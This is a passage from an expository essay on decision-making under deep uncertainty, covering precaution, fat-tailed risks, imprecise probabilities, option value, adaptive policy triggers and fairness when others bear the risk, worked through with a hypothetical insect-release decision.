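The order matters if the insects have a one in 100,000 chance of escaping from the pilot and doing the full damage. Stewart's rule still selects the pilot, because its expected utility barely changes. An agency that put avoiding catastrophe first would decline the pilot, however valuable it was. The precaution might itself be a moral catastrophe. *Reasonable precaution or unjust discrimination?* (Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne, 2023) uses a model with this kind of strict priority to examine rules that bar men who have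 sex with men from donating blood.

### Fat tails and the dismal theorem

If a catastrophe is bad enough, even a very small chance of it can dominate an expected utility calculation. With invented numbers, suppose a technology has a 1% chance of killing 1,000 people, a 0.5% chance of killing 2,000, a 0.25% chance of killing 4,000, and so on. The probability halves each time the loss doubles, so every line adds the same ten expected deaths:

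(1% × 1,000) + (0.5% × 2,000) + (0.25% × 4,000) + … = 10 + 10 + 10 + …

With no upper limit on the loss, the sum grows forever, and the distribution is said to have a fat tail. If the probability instead fell to a quarter each time the loss doubled, the sum would be 10 + 5 + 2.5 + …, which never exceeds 20.

*Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk* (Rendall, 2017) recounts the debate over the economist Martin Weitzman's 2009 argument that climate change might have a tail of the first kind. Weitzman reviewed 22 studies and warned of a small but significant chance of 10 or even 20 degrees of warming, with a "disastrous collapse of planetary welfare". According to what he called the dismal theorem, the possible losses in the tail can be large enough to outweigh all the more likely outcomes in a cost–benefit analysis.

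William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that such a disaster would require several improbable things at once. The climate would have to be unusually sensitive to emissions and the damage unusually severe, while scientists and governments remained complacent as the warning signs accumulated. He also feared that anyone who accepted the theorem would "drown in a sea of anxiety" over countless infinitely bad outcomes, and might even start wars to prevent barely visible shifts of power in the far future.

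Weitzman answered with an example about fire insurance. One adviser says that you don't need full cover because houses like yours rarely burn down, and an equally credible adviser says that you do. Tossing a coin would be a poor way to choose, because the two possible mistakes have very different costs. In Rendall's numerical version, one adviser puts the chance of a fire at one in 10,000 and has a 60% chance of being right, while the other puts it at one in 1,000. The weighted average is 0.046%, so $500,000 of cover has an expected value of about $230. It is worth buying for $200, even though the adviser who is more likely to be right would value it at only $50.

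This reasoning breaks down if the loss is literally infinite. Cutting emissions has a minute chance of leading to economic depression, militarist governments and nuclear war. Any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinite, so both cutting emissions and raising them would have infinitely bad expected results. Rendall therefore takes Weitzman to mean an enormous but finite loss, in which case both the probabilities and the size of the worst possible loss matter. In the example with the halving probabilities, the total is 110 expected deaths if no disaster can kill more than about a million people, and 230 if the limit is about four billion. An analyst who cannot test the tail has to defend both the limit and the rate at which the probabilities fall.

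### Cut-offs and real possibilities

To prevent remote disasters from dominating the decision, many regulators ignore risks below some cut-off, under the *de minimis* principle. If the cut-off is one in a million, ten separate ways for the insect to do harm, each with a chance of one in two million, would all fall below it, although their total is one in 200,000. The same cut-off would be too high for some disasters. A one in two million chance of destroying the Earth amounts to 3,250 expected deaths, given the world population of 6.5 billion that Ord and colleagues used for the Large Hadron Collider. Even when a calculated risk is below the cut-off, it may not be safe to ignore, because the chance of an error in the calculation may be far larger than the calculated risk.

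Another approach, proposed by Hopster (2021) in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, is to take precautions against a catastrophe only if there is enough evidence to consider it a real possibility. Once a scenario passes that test, the worse the catastrophe would be, the less further evidence is needed. Applying the test first prevents people from justifying a precaution simply by imagining a bigger disaster. Hopster thinks fears about the health effects of 5G networks fail the test because they seem to have no credible scientific basis. The collapse of the West Antarctic marine ice sheet passes the test and could eventually raise sea levels by about 3.3 metres, although scientists cannot say how fast the ice will melt or where the tipping point lies.

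In such cases, Hopster argues, cost–benefit analysts must either leave the collapse out or invent a precise probability for it. He thinks it is better to debate openly how much evidence and how much harm should trigger precautions. But he still thinks real possibilities come with some information about probability, because the evidence that makes a threat credible also helps us judge how likely it is.

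Researchers disagree about how to combine that evidence with doubts about it. Suppose a model puts the chance of collapse at 18%, and scientists think the model has a 50% chance of being sound. Multiplying the two gives 9%. The philosophers J. Adam Carter and Martin Peterson think this is backwards, because it means that the less people trust a model, the less precaution they need. Hopster defends multiplication when the outcome is already the worst realistic one. He attributes the contrary intuition to people imagining something worse, such as the sea rising two metres when the forecast was at most one.

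His answer seems incomplete, because the same outcome can happen if the model is wrong. If the insect agency multiplied its main model's 0.1% by its 90% confidence in that model, it would get 0.09%, and doubt would appear to make the insect safer. Including the rival model raises the estimate to 0.29%. Doubt about a model should reduce concern only when there is reason to think the model overstates the danger.

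The result of a plausibility test also depends on what scientists know at the time, as shown by changing views on whether colliders could make black holes. When manufacturers began using chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators, a regulator applying the test would have found no threat to the ozone layer, because nobody had yet thought of one.

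## Acting in stages and keeping options open

An agency rarely has to decide everything at once. It can run a pilot, look at the results, and then release the insect, stop or wait. Deciding in stages can partly make up for a poor model, because the agency can find some mistakes while there is still time to correct them. But several of the cautious rules give odd results when applied to more than one choice.

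### Two bets that guarantee a profit

Elga uses two bets on the same statement, such as "it will rain tomorrow", to argue against sets of probabilities. A bettor who cares only about money is offered Bet A and, immediately after accepting or rejecting it, Bet B. The bettor knows from the start that both offers are coming and learns nothing about the weather in between.

| Bet | Payoff if it rains | Payoff if it stays dry | Expected value if the chance of rain is 10% | Expected value if it is 80% |
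|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10 | 15 | 12.5 | −5 |
| B | 15 | −10 | −7.5 | 10 |
| A and B together | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Suppose the evidence supports only a range from 10% to 80% for the chance of rain. Maxmin expected utility ranks options by their lowest expected utility across that range, so Bet A alone is worth −5 and Bet B alone is worth −7.5. A bettor who considers them one at a time rejects both, although accepting both would have guaranteed a gain of 5. A bettor with a single probability cannot make this mistake, because Bet A is worth taking if that probability is below 60%, Bet B is worth taking if it is above 40%, and every probability meets at least one of those conditions.

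A regulator could make the same mistake with two new crops, one that fails in wet summers and one that fails in dry ones. If it judges each crop separately, it may reject both, even though farmers who planted the two together would profit in either kind of summer.

Elga rejects several ways out. One is to bet as if the chance of rain were the midpoint of the range, 45%. But evidence too vague to support a belief of exactly 45% is also too vague to require someone to value a ticket that pays $100 if it rains at exactly $45. Another is to narrow the range to fit the bettor's earlier choices, so that rejecting Bet A moves it to between 60% and 80%. By the same reasoning, putting on a raincoat should make people more confident that it will rain. Elga finds no acceptable rule for acting on a set of probabilities, and concludes that a perfectly rational person assigns a single probability to every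 claim.

### Looking ahead, planning and committing

The bettor can avoid the trap by working backwards from Bet B:

1. After accepting Bet A, accepting Bet B guarantees 5, while rejecting it leaves Bet A on its own, which could be worth −5. The bettor would accept.
2. After rejecting Bet A, accepting Bet B could be worth −7.5, while rejecting it is worth 0. The bettor would reject.
3. Accepting Bet A therefore leads to 5 and rejecting it leads to 0, so the bettor should accept Bet A and then Bet B.

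Chandler proves in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that this works for any range. A person who follows maxmin expected utility will take at least one of the bets if they are certain that they will later choose rationally, have the same beliefs about the weather and remember what they did. The proof does not extend to more permissive rules such as E-admissibility, which allows any option that is best under at least one probability in the set. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) conceded that his argument does not rule out maxmin expected utility, but noted that people who follow it may pay to avoid information.

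Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, objects that looking ahead requires people to predict their own choices. Someone with only a vague idea of the chance of rain tends to decide on a whim, and might take a bet at ten o'clock but turn down the same bet at five past. The objection seems right about individuals but less convincing about an agency that publishes its rule and the range it uses, since outsiders could work out what it will do next.

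Other theorists would let the bettor reject Bet A while planning to accept Bet B, but then require them to follow the plan. Elga objects that a person who has rejected Bet A and a person who never heard of it face the same gains and losses from Bet B, so if one may reject Bet B, the other may too. He thinks "Don't break plans!" is no more plausible as a basic rule of rationality than "Don't break mirrors!" Defenders of resolute choice, the view that people should carry out their plans even when they would now prefer not to, answer that in some situations those who keep their plans do better by their own standards. An agency can often avoid the dispute by signing a contract or asking for a law that binds it, which removes the later choice.

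Bradley and Steele (2014) reply in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga's assumptions are too strong. As Seamus Bradley (2019) restates their position in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories*, a rule is at fault if it requires people to accept a sure loss, but not if it merely permits them to. E-admissibility passes this test because it permits people to reject both bets but doesn't require them to. This is a fair answer to the charge of irrationality, but it offers little help to an official who wants a rule that keeps the agency out of trouble.

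Bradley also examines three newer rules, by Sarah Moss, Susanna Rinard and Rohan Sud, which all forbid rejecting both bets. Under Moss's rule, for instance, a person acts on one probability from the set and seldom switches to another partway through a sequence. Bradley then tries the rules on Ellsberg's urn, with two separate draws. No single probability fits most people's preferences there, so all three rules forbid those preferences. Anyone who adopted a set of probabilities to make sense of them would have to give those preferences up. Maxmin expected utility, combined with looking ahead, handles both the urn and Elga's bets, so the main remaining objection to it is its trouble with information.

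### Refusing free information

For a person who uses a single probability distribution, free information can never make a decision worse on average. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, explain the theorem behind this, which I. J. Good published in 1967. A person who has the evidence can pick the best option for each possible finding, and the option they would have picked without it is still available.

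In one example, a coin toss selects one of two urns and someone draws a ball from it. A bet wins 3 if the ball is black and loses 1 if it is white. If one urn holds only black balls and the other only white, the bet is worth 1 on average to a person who doesn't know which urn the coin selected. A person who finds out before deciding will bet only when it is the black urn, which raises the average to 1.5.

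Now suppose each urn holds ten balls, and that ten black and ten white balls are split between them in some unknown way. The chance of black is still 50%, so the bet is still worth 1. But once the person learns which urn it is, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 100%. Under maxmin expected utility, they would then refuse to bet and get 0. A person who foresees this would pay up to 1 to avoid learning which urn it is.

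Al-Najjar and Weinstein use a two-stage version of Ellsberg's urn to argue that such behaviour discredits aversion to ambiguity. Their urn has 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in an unknown proportion, and a winning bet pays $10. As before, a cautious player prefers betting on "red or yellow" to betting on "black or yellow". The first bet has an expected value of $6.67 whatever the mix of red and yellow, while the second could have an expected value as low as $3.33.

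Suppose someone draws the ball and offers to tell the player, for free, whether it is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, the chance of black is between 1/3 and 1, and the chance of red is between 0 and 2/3. Black now looks safer, so the player switches. The player can foresee this switch, so agreeing to hear the news amounts to holding the bet on "black or yellow", which looked worse at the start. The player therefore refuses to listen and would pay up to $3.33 to avoid being told. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think a statistician who behaved like this should be embarrassed.

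A player who keeps to the original plan runs into a different problem. Suppose the player can pay $3 before the draw to add a $10 prize for yellow, then learns whether the ball is yellow and, if it isn't, bets on black or red. Without the extra prize, the best plan is to bet on black, which is worth at least $3.33, while red could be worth nothing. With the prize, and after the fee, a plan to bet on black could be worth as little as $0.33, while a plan to bet on red is worth $3.67. So if the ball isn't yellow, the player bets on red after paying the fee, but on black otherwise. By then the fee can't be recovered and the yellow prize can't be won, yet the choice still depends on whether the player spent the $3. Economists call this honouring a sunk cost and teach students not to do it.

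### Two out of three properties

Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, accepts these examples and denies that they are embarrassing. He argues that a theory can fully keep only two of three attractive properties:

- **Consequentialism:** a person's choice at any point depends only on what can still happen.
- **Dynamic consistency:** the person later carries out the plan that looked best at the start.
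- **Generality:** the theory allows any attitude to ambiguity, including the usual choices on Ellsberg's urn.

Expected utility satisfies both consequentialism and dynamic consistency because it obeys the sure-thing principle. The usual choices on the urn violate that principle, so anyone who wants to allow them must weaken one of the two. The player who honours a sunk cost gives up consequentialism, and the player who refuses to hear about the yellow ball gives up dynamic consistency.

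Economists who apply these theories have mostly limited generality instead, by admitting only sets of probabilities that can be built up stage by stage, which they call rectangular. For the urn, such a set would combine every possible chance of yellow with every possible chance of black among the remaining balls. The chance of black could then be anything from one in nine to certainty, although the player knows that exactly a third of the balls are black. The preference for "red or yellow" also disappears. This is a serious drawback when people have counted the black balls.

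Siniscalchi would give up dynamic consistency. On his account, the player refuses to listen because listening removes the ability to stick to "red or yellow", not because the player dislikes information. If the player could make a binding commitment to a plan, information could do no harm, because one available plan would be to ignore it. He also gives a variant in which the information is useful to a player who can commit. The player can bet on "black or yellow" or on red without hearing anything, or can hear whether the ball is yellow and then choose. A player who could commit would listen and plan to bet on yellow if the ball is yellow and on red otherwise, which is worth $6.67. A player who can't commit will switch to black when the ball isn't yellow, so listening is worth only $3.33, the same as not listening.

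This explains the behaviour well but doesn't entirely justify it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein anticipate the argument and object that a smoker who throws away cigarettes is guarding against a physical craving, while the player is guarding against a way of reasoning that they are free to change. Siniscalchi answers that people may think over their preferences, decide to keep them, and then reasonably plan around them.

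Hill (2013), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, thinks the conflict rests on a mistake. A plan has to cover the situations the person expects might arise, which may differ from those in a theorist's diagram. For example, an investor in a drug company might expect to hear whether a trial went badly, to hear the full results, or to hear nothing. Hill proves that once the plan covers all of these situations, aversion to ambiguity is compatible with both consequentialism and dynamic consistency. He also finds that people will refuse free information only if accepting it would mean losing other information they had been expecting.

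Hill's reply works best when people are unsure what they will learn, but the player at the urn has been told exactly what they could learn. In that case Hill's condition requires a rectangular set of probability distributions, and any rectangular set that keeps the chance of black at exactly one in three contains only one distribution. The player must then either stop being averse to ambiguity or stop believing the stated number of black balls.

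This dispute mostly doesn't affect the insect agency. Release and the pilot both get worse as the chance of harm rises, so the rival model gives the worst case whatever the result of a test of known accuracy. Under maxmin expected utility, the agency would therefore value such a test the same way as an orthodox agency that believed the rival model. The problem could return if the agency had to choose between two regions and its models disagreed about which was safer.

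### What waiting is worth

Later information is useful only to someone who can still act on it. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and work by Claude Henry in the same year introduced what economists call quasi-option value, the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible act. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* derives it using the example of a government deciding whether to preserve a forest or clear it for farming. Clearing is permanent, so the government can change its decision later only if it preserves the forest now.

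There are two periods. Farming brings in D₀ in the first and D₁ in the second. The standing forest is worth V₀ in the first period, and in the second it turns out to be worth either a high amount, with probability p, or a low one. The government has three choices:

clear now = D₀ + D₁

preserve for good = V₀ + (p × high value) + ((1 − p) × low value)

wait = V₀ + (p × the larger of the high value and D₁) + ((1 − p) × the larger of the low value and D₁)

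Suppose farming is worth 80 now and 120 later, and the forest is worth 20 now and, with equal probability, 300 or 40 later. Clearing now is worth 200 and preserving for good is worth 190 on average, so clearing is the better immediate commitment. A government that waits can keep the forest if it proves valuable and clear it if it doesn't, which is worth 20 + 150 + 60 = 230 on average. The option value is the gain over the better immediate commitment, which is 30 here.

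That gain depends on finding out the forest's value before the second period. If the government learns nothing more by then, it must make the same choice in both cases. Its best choice after waiting is to keep the forest, for a total of 190, which is less than it would have gained by clearing at once.

The same reasoning applies to investors. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) connects it with Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's work on irreversible investments whose returns become clearer with time. A company that builds a factory gives up the chance to wait for better information, and should count the value of that chance as part of the factory's cost.

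Few studies estimate how much keeping options open matters in practice. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but had a smaller effect than ordinary questions such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up an Iowa lake, by contrast, the chance to learn more for a year before committing was worth over 75% of what respondents would pay for the improvement, though the sample was too small to settle much.

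### When the insect agency should wait

Suppose the agency gives its main model a 90% chance of being correct, so that the averaged chance of harm is 0.29% and release is worth 70.7. If it knew for certain whether the insect was harmful, it would release a harmless one for 100 and decline a harmful one for 0. That knowledge would raise the expected value to 99.7, a gain of 29. If a year's delay costs 10, waiting pays only if

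chance that the year reveals the truth × 29 > 10

so the chance must be above about 34%. Learning only which model is correct would be worth less. The agency would release the insect if the main model was right and run the pilot if the rival was, for an average of 85.8. This is a gain of about 15, and the chance of learning it would have to be above about 66%.

An agency that used maxmin expected utility would be more willing to wait. Its baseline is the pilot's value of 48.8 under the rival model. Knowing the truth would raise that to 98, so about a 20% chance of finding out would be enough to justify waiting.

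All these figures depend on a realistic chance of learning something. Before postponing a decision, the agency should ask what observation would settle the dispute and who will make it. If a neighbouring country has released the insect and is monitoring it closely, waiting a year could be worthwhile. If nobody can name such an observation, the agency loses 10 by waiting and will face the same two models a year later.

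Delay can also cause irreversible harm. The OECD notes that postponing cuts in emissions avoids sinking money into measures that may prove unnecessary, but allows warming to continue in the meantime, and some of that damage may be permanent. In the insect example, suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the pest will cause a catastrophe during the year of waiting, also with a value of −10,000. This adds 10 to the expected loss from delay and raises the required chance of learning the truth from 34% to 69%. Even without this added risk, three years of waiting would lose 30 in total, more than the 29 that perfect knowledge would be worth, even if the third year brings a definite answer.

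### Pilots that are too small

A pilot lets the agency learn while gaining some of the benefit, but finding no harm means little if the pilot was unlikely to detect it. Suppose a pilot would detect a harmful insect only one time in ten, because the damage takes years to appear or requires a large population. Finding no harm would then lower the chance of harm only from 0.29% to 0.26%, so an official who announced that the insect had "passed its trial" would be overstating the evidence.

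The agency can work out in advance how sensitive the pilot needs to be. Release becomes the better choice once the chance of harm falls below 0.42%. If the agency starts from the rival model's 2%, a clean result lowers the chance that far only if the pilot had at least a 79% chance of exposing a harmful insect. The agency should ask its scientists whether they would defend that figure before the pilot starts, because afterwards everyone will have a stake in the result.

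Containment limits what a trial can reveal. A sealed greenhouse protects native pollinators from the insects, but it also prevents anyone from seeing how the insects would affect them. A trial on an island would reveal more but put more at risk. The agency could expand in steps, each large enough to test something the last one couldn't and small enough for the agency to contain the damage. It could also make the release easier to reverse, for instance by choosing a strain that dies out unless people keep releasing it.

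### Adaptive plans with agreed triggers

Expanding in steps works better if people agree beforehand on what would make them stop. Marjolijn Haasnoot and her colleagues developed a method for this called dynamic adaptive policy pathways. Planners list the available measures and estimate the conditions under which each would stop meeting its goals. They then map which measures could follow which, and start with one that doesn't close off the others. They also choose signs to monitor and set the readings, called triggers, at which officials must begin the next measure.

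Britain's Environment Agency adopted a plan of this kind in 2012 to protect London and the Thames estuary from tidal flooding. The plan set out alternatives for later in the century, including improving the Thames Barrier and building a new one, but the agency did not choose between them at the start. It monitors sea level and other indicators and can bring the work forward if conditions change. After the plan's first full review, the agency published an update in 2023 that moved the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050. It will be decades before anyone knows whether that change was enough.

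Sea level suits this method because it rises slowly and people can measure it. An insect population might grow much faster. If it doubles every month and officials need six months to approve and start a response, it will be 64 times as large when the response begins. The trigger therefore has to be at most one sixty-fourth of the population that the agency could still control, and monitoring has to be able to detect that few insects. If it can't, the agency has no working trigger and should treat the release as irreversible.

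Publishing the agreed triggers also makes it harder for officials to reinterpret a bad reading, which they may be tempted to do once the agency has spent money on a pilot and farmers are waiting for the result. But triggers cover only the dangers that somebody thought to measure, so the plan should require officials to stop and reconsider if the pilot team finds another danger, such as the insects carrying a plant virus, even if every reading is within its limits.

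## Deciding when other people bear the risk

The officials who set a trigger are seldom the people who would suffer if it came too late. So far, the release example has treated all the gains and losses as if they fell on one party. Suppose they are divided like this:

| Group | If harmless | If harmful | Expected utility, main model | Expected utility, rival model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers who want the insect | 90 | −1,000 | 88.9 | 68.2 |
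| Local beekeepers | 10 | −3,000 | 7.0 | −50.2 |
| Neighbouring country | 0 | −2,000 | −2 | −40 |
| People not yet born | 0 | −4,000 | −4 | −80 |
| Total | 100 | −10,000 | 89.9 | −102 |

The farmers expect to gain under either model, so they have little reason to care which is correct. The expected outcome for their neighbours and people not yet born is a loss under both. Even if the agency knew the exact chance of harm, it would still have to decide whether to let the farmers gain by putting others at risk.

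### Whose attitude to risk should count

People who agree about the odds and the stakes can still reasonably differ over how much weight to give the worse outcomes. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, represents the difference with a function r. For an option with two outcomes,

value = worse outcome + r(chance of the better outcome) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

If r(p) = p, the rule is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the person is cautious. Suppose studying law gives a 99% chance of a career worth 1, and studying music gives a 10% chance of a career worth 10, with failure worth 0 in both cases. Music is slightly better by expected utility, at 1 against 0.99. For the cautious person, law is better, at 0.98 against 0.1. Buchak thinks either choice is reasonable.

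Under Buchak's Risk Principle, someone choosing for another person should use that person's attitude to risk if they know it, and otherwise assume the most cautious attitude a reasonable person could have. She tentatively puts the limit of reasonable caution near caring five times as much about the worse half of the outcomes as about the better half, or roughly r(p) = p^2.5. Maximin is beyond that limit because it gives no weight to the chance of doing well.

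At the averaged 0.29% chance of harm, this attitude lowers the value of release from 70.7 to 26.9, but the value of the pilot only from 58.4 to 55.9. The agency should then run the pilot. It would prefer release only if the chance of harm were below about 0.17%, instead of 0.42%.

Buchak supports the principle with the example of a driver who finds that the back seatbelts in a shared car are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to drive them without seatbelts, but doesn't need it to repair the belts and arrive late, even if they would all have preferred to risk the ride. Buchak admits that she doesn't know why people may complain about too much risk but not about too much caution.

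The seatbelt case is also easy, since caution only makes people late. In Buchak's climate example, unrestricted emissions carry a 5% chance of disaster and are worth 500 to everyone if no disaster happens. Restrictions cut the chance to 1%, but are worth 0 without a disaster. A disaster is worth −10,000 to future people and −1,000 to present people. Expected utility favours unrestricted emissions even for future people (−25 against −100), but with the risk function r(p) = p^2.5 they prefer restrictions (−248 against −764). If present people are neutral about risk, restrictions lower their expected utility by 435. Buchak answers that future people are at least as numerous and have more at stake, so their preferences must count for at least as much.

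That answer works less well when caution endangers someone else. If the agency declines the insect, farm workers remain exposed to the existing pesticide, a risk they might also reject. The agency may not know the workers' or the neighbours' attitude to risk, and extreme caution for one group could require the opposite decision from extreme caution for the other.

In *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen disputes the claim that we should be risk-avoidant when our choices mainly affect future people. Some have concluded that this claim makes preventing human extinction less desirable, because continued survival carries serious risks of its own.

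### Harsanyi and Rawls behind the veil

Another way to be fair to everyone is to choose as if you did not know which person you were. The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls both used this idea, which Rawls called the veil of ignorance, but they reached conflicting conclusions.

A society of 100 people might have to choose between two policies. One leaves 90 of them at a well-being of 80 and ten at 10. The other leaves everyone at 70. Harsanyi assumed that a person behind the veil of ignorance should reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone, and should maximise expected utility. They would then choose the unequal policy, which is worth 73. Rawls allowed no probabilities behind the veil and had people compare policies by their worst position, which favours the equal policy because its worst position is 70 rather than 10.

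They disagree because Harsanyi replaces the missing probabilities with equal ones, while Rawls thinks ignorance gives no basis for assigning any. Assigning equal probabilities seems natural when the possibilities are individual people. If the possibilities were instead the two social positions, "well off" and "badly off", equal probabilities would make the unequal policy worth only 45. For the insect, Harsanyi's approach leads to averaging the models, which favoured release, and Rawls's leads to maximin, which favoured declining. However, Rawls proposed maximin for a society's basic institutions under special conditions, not as a general rule for decisions. Gardiner later adapted those conditions for the precautionary principle.

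Buchak's *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* takes a middle position, combining equal chances with a cautious attitude to risk. With r(p) = p^2.5, the unequal policy is worth 63.8, which is less than the equal one. If only one person in the hundred were badly off, the unequal policy would be worth 78.3, which is more than the equal one.

Her method has drawn two criticisms. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, considers the equal-chance assumption untenable in the form she needs. *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* argues that when outcomes are uncertain, her approach can recommend an option that every rational individual affected would reject, and can guarantee a worse distribution. The second criticism seems more damaging, since it is hard to defend a policy as fair to people who all oppose it for good reasons.

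### When one person may put another at risk

A veil of ignorance makes a group's choice resemble one person's gamble, but real people can object that nobody asked them. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from that objection and argues that everyone has a presumptive right not to be exposed to risks by others. The right cannot be absolute, or nobody could drive a car. Hansson therefore accepts an exposure if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. For example, drivers endanger each other, but each benefits from being allowed to drive.

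The neighbouring country in the release example gets nothing in return for its risk, so Hansson's account does not permit the agency to impose that risk, however much the farmers gain. The beekeepers' case is harder because release works to their advantage under the main model but to their disadvantage under the rival model. The account gives no clear answer for them without a decision about how to treat the disagreement between the models.

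Rowe and Voorhoeve (2019), in *Egalitarianism under severe uncertainty*, ask how such disagreement affects fairness. They want policies to improve both people's prospects and how their lives turn out, and to reduce inequality in both. They also hold that people may reasonably count missing probabilities as a burden that lowers the value of a prospect.

*The Moral Burden of Ambiguity Aversion* (Jabarian 2020) illustrates Rowe and Voorhoeve's view with two patients, Ann and Bea. Without treatment, each will go blind and have a lifetime well-being of 50. If cured, each will have 80. One treatment is equally likely to cure both patients or neither. Another cures exactly one, and each patient is equally likely to be the one cured. Under either treatment, each patient's expected well-being is 65 and the expected total is 130. Rowe and Voorhoeve prefer the first treatment because it leaves neither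 patient worse off than the other.

Now suppose nobody knows the odds, and the doctor gives 60% of the weight to the worst case and 40% to the best. Each patient's prospect falls to 62 under both treatments, but the treatments differ for the pair:

- **Both or neither:** the average well-being will be 50 or 80, with unknown odds, so the cautious value is 62.
- **Exactly one:** the average will certainly be 65, but one patient will be blind and the other cured.

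If the doctor would give up more than 3 points of average well-being to avoid that inequality, curing both or neither is still better; otherwise, curing exactly one is better. Rowe and Voorhoeve do not settle how much average well-being to give up for equality. Their view has the strange implication that uncertainty about the whole group can be a reason to guarantee that somebody loses.

The view also supports paying for protection. A partial cure certain to leave both patients at 63 would be worth less than a treatment with an even chance of curing both or neither, but more than that treatment if its odds were unknown. The British government faced a similar choice during the 2009 swine flu pandemic, when it had to decide whether to spend £1.2 billion, 1% of that year's health budget, on preparations that included antivirals and vaccine for the whole population.

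Jabarian objects to a general preference for known odds. He models a two-dose treatment as two draws from an urn of black and white balls, with the first ball put back before the second draw. The patient recovers if the colours match. If half the balls are black, the chance of recovery is 50%. If an unknown share p is black, the chance is p² + (1 − p)², which is never below 50%. A doctor who always avoided unknown odds would reject the second urn, although it is at least as good whatever its mix. A doctor who calculated its worst case would not reject it, because that is also 50%.

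### Effects that nobody can foresee

The table lists only groups whose losses somebody has thought of. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) recounts a priest's story that his predecessor at Passau cathedral had saved Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube when both were boys. Whether or not it is true, the story illustrates an argument the philosopher James Lenman made in 2000. If the rightness of an act depends on all its consequences, and most of them lie in a distant future that nobody can foresee, then people have almost no idea which acts are right.

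An action's effects can grow over time rather than fade. Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, points out that helping someone across a road delays other people by a few seconds, which can change which children they conceive and everything those children go on to do. These effects also won't simply cancel out. If a million independent effects are each worth +1 or −1 with equal chances, their total will be, on average, about 800 away from zero.

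Greaves thinks that although this keeps us from knowing which act will turn out best, we can still know which is the better choice. Delaying a stranger might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might not delaying them, and we have no reason to think either more likely. The two possibilities therefore cancel out when we compare expected values. She calls this simple cluelessness. Lenman argues that having no reason to favour either possibility doesn't justify giving them equal probability, because the result can depend on how someone lists the possibilities. Greaves thinks this is much less of a problem in these cases.

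In complex cluelessness, there are reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Mosquito nets save children's lives. This may raise the future population, or lower it by reducing birth rates, and it is unclear whether a larger population would be good. The reasons on each side aren't symmetrical, so assigning equal probabilities to the outcomes would be arbitrary. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that the problem is worse than she believes.

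Mogensen applies this to a choice between the Against Malaria Foundation, which funds nets, and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to critically ill children. A wish costs about $7,500 on average, while the charity evaluator GiveWell put the cost of saving a young child's life with nets at about $4,500. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, give a version with invented numbers, in which the future is worth −100 if resources run out and 50 if they don't:

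| Donation | Value to the child | Chance that resources run out | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nets | 10 | 30% to 80% | 15 to −60 |
| Wish | 1 | 30% | 6 |

Nets are better if they leave the chance of depletion below 36%, and worse if they leave it above that. Under maximality, the donor may therefore choose either. Mogensen concludes that nobody has a compelling decision theory that accounts for both long-run effects and the depth of our uncertainty and still supports the usual rankings of charities.

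### Setting aside what cannot be judged

Kollin and colleagues propose "bracketing" (leaving out) the effects that a donor is clueless about. In "bottom-up" bracketing, the donor ignores each beneficiary for whom neither option is clearly better, then adds up the effects on the rest. Only the two children remain, so the nets are better by 10 to 1.

Bottom-up bracketing can go badly wrong. Suppose option A gives one person 1 for certain and gives 10 to either a second or a third person, but nobody knows which. Option B gives the first person nothing and gives 20 to whichever of the other two would get nothing under A. B's total is 20 and A's is 11, whatever happens. But neither option is clearly better for the second or third person individually, so bottom-up bracketing leaves them out and picks A. Kollin and colleagues prefer a "top-down" version, which uses the largest groups for which the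 comparison is clear. In this case the largest group is all three people, so the top-down version picks B. Both versions can produce circular preferences, though a modified rule for sequences of choices keeps people from giving up value for nothing.

In a related argument, Anthony DiGiovanni claims that our ignorance of long-run consequences leaves an impartial altruist with no justified view about which action does more good. The Effective Altruism Forum held a competition for replies in August 2026. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that it drew 76 essays and that the judges, who included Mogensen and DiGiovanni, had not significantly changed their minds.

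The winning essay, by Elliott Thornley, uses random choice to rule out options that are not best under any probability in the set. For instance, maximality permits the island release, which is worth 64 if the insect is harmless and −2,000 if not. But a lottery with an 11% chance of full release and an 89% chance of the pilot has expected values of 64.4 and −1,545 in those two cases, so it is better in both. Jesse Clifton, another judge, doubted that people must prefer such lotteries. He also noted that an option can be best under one probability distribution and terrible under another.

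Magnus Vinding argued for degrees of preference instead of a yes-or-no answer. One measure he suggested divides the difference between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. For the donations, this gives (−22.5 − 6) ÷ 37.5, or −0.76, in favour of the wish. Lowering the upper limit on the chance of depletion from 80% to 40% would change the result to 0.2 in favour of the nets. That supports Clifton's worry that the limits of such ranges are too vague to guide decisions reliably.

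*Bottom-Up Bracketing*, a pseudonymous essay (Impartial Partially, 2026), defends the simpler kind of bracketing by arguing that moral reasons come from individual people. In the example with three people, only the first has a clear complaint. Mogensen answered that this depends on how one identifies people. If we give a name to whoever would receive the 20, that person is certain to lose when the donor chooses A.

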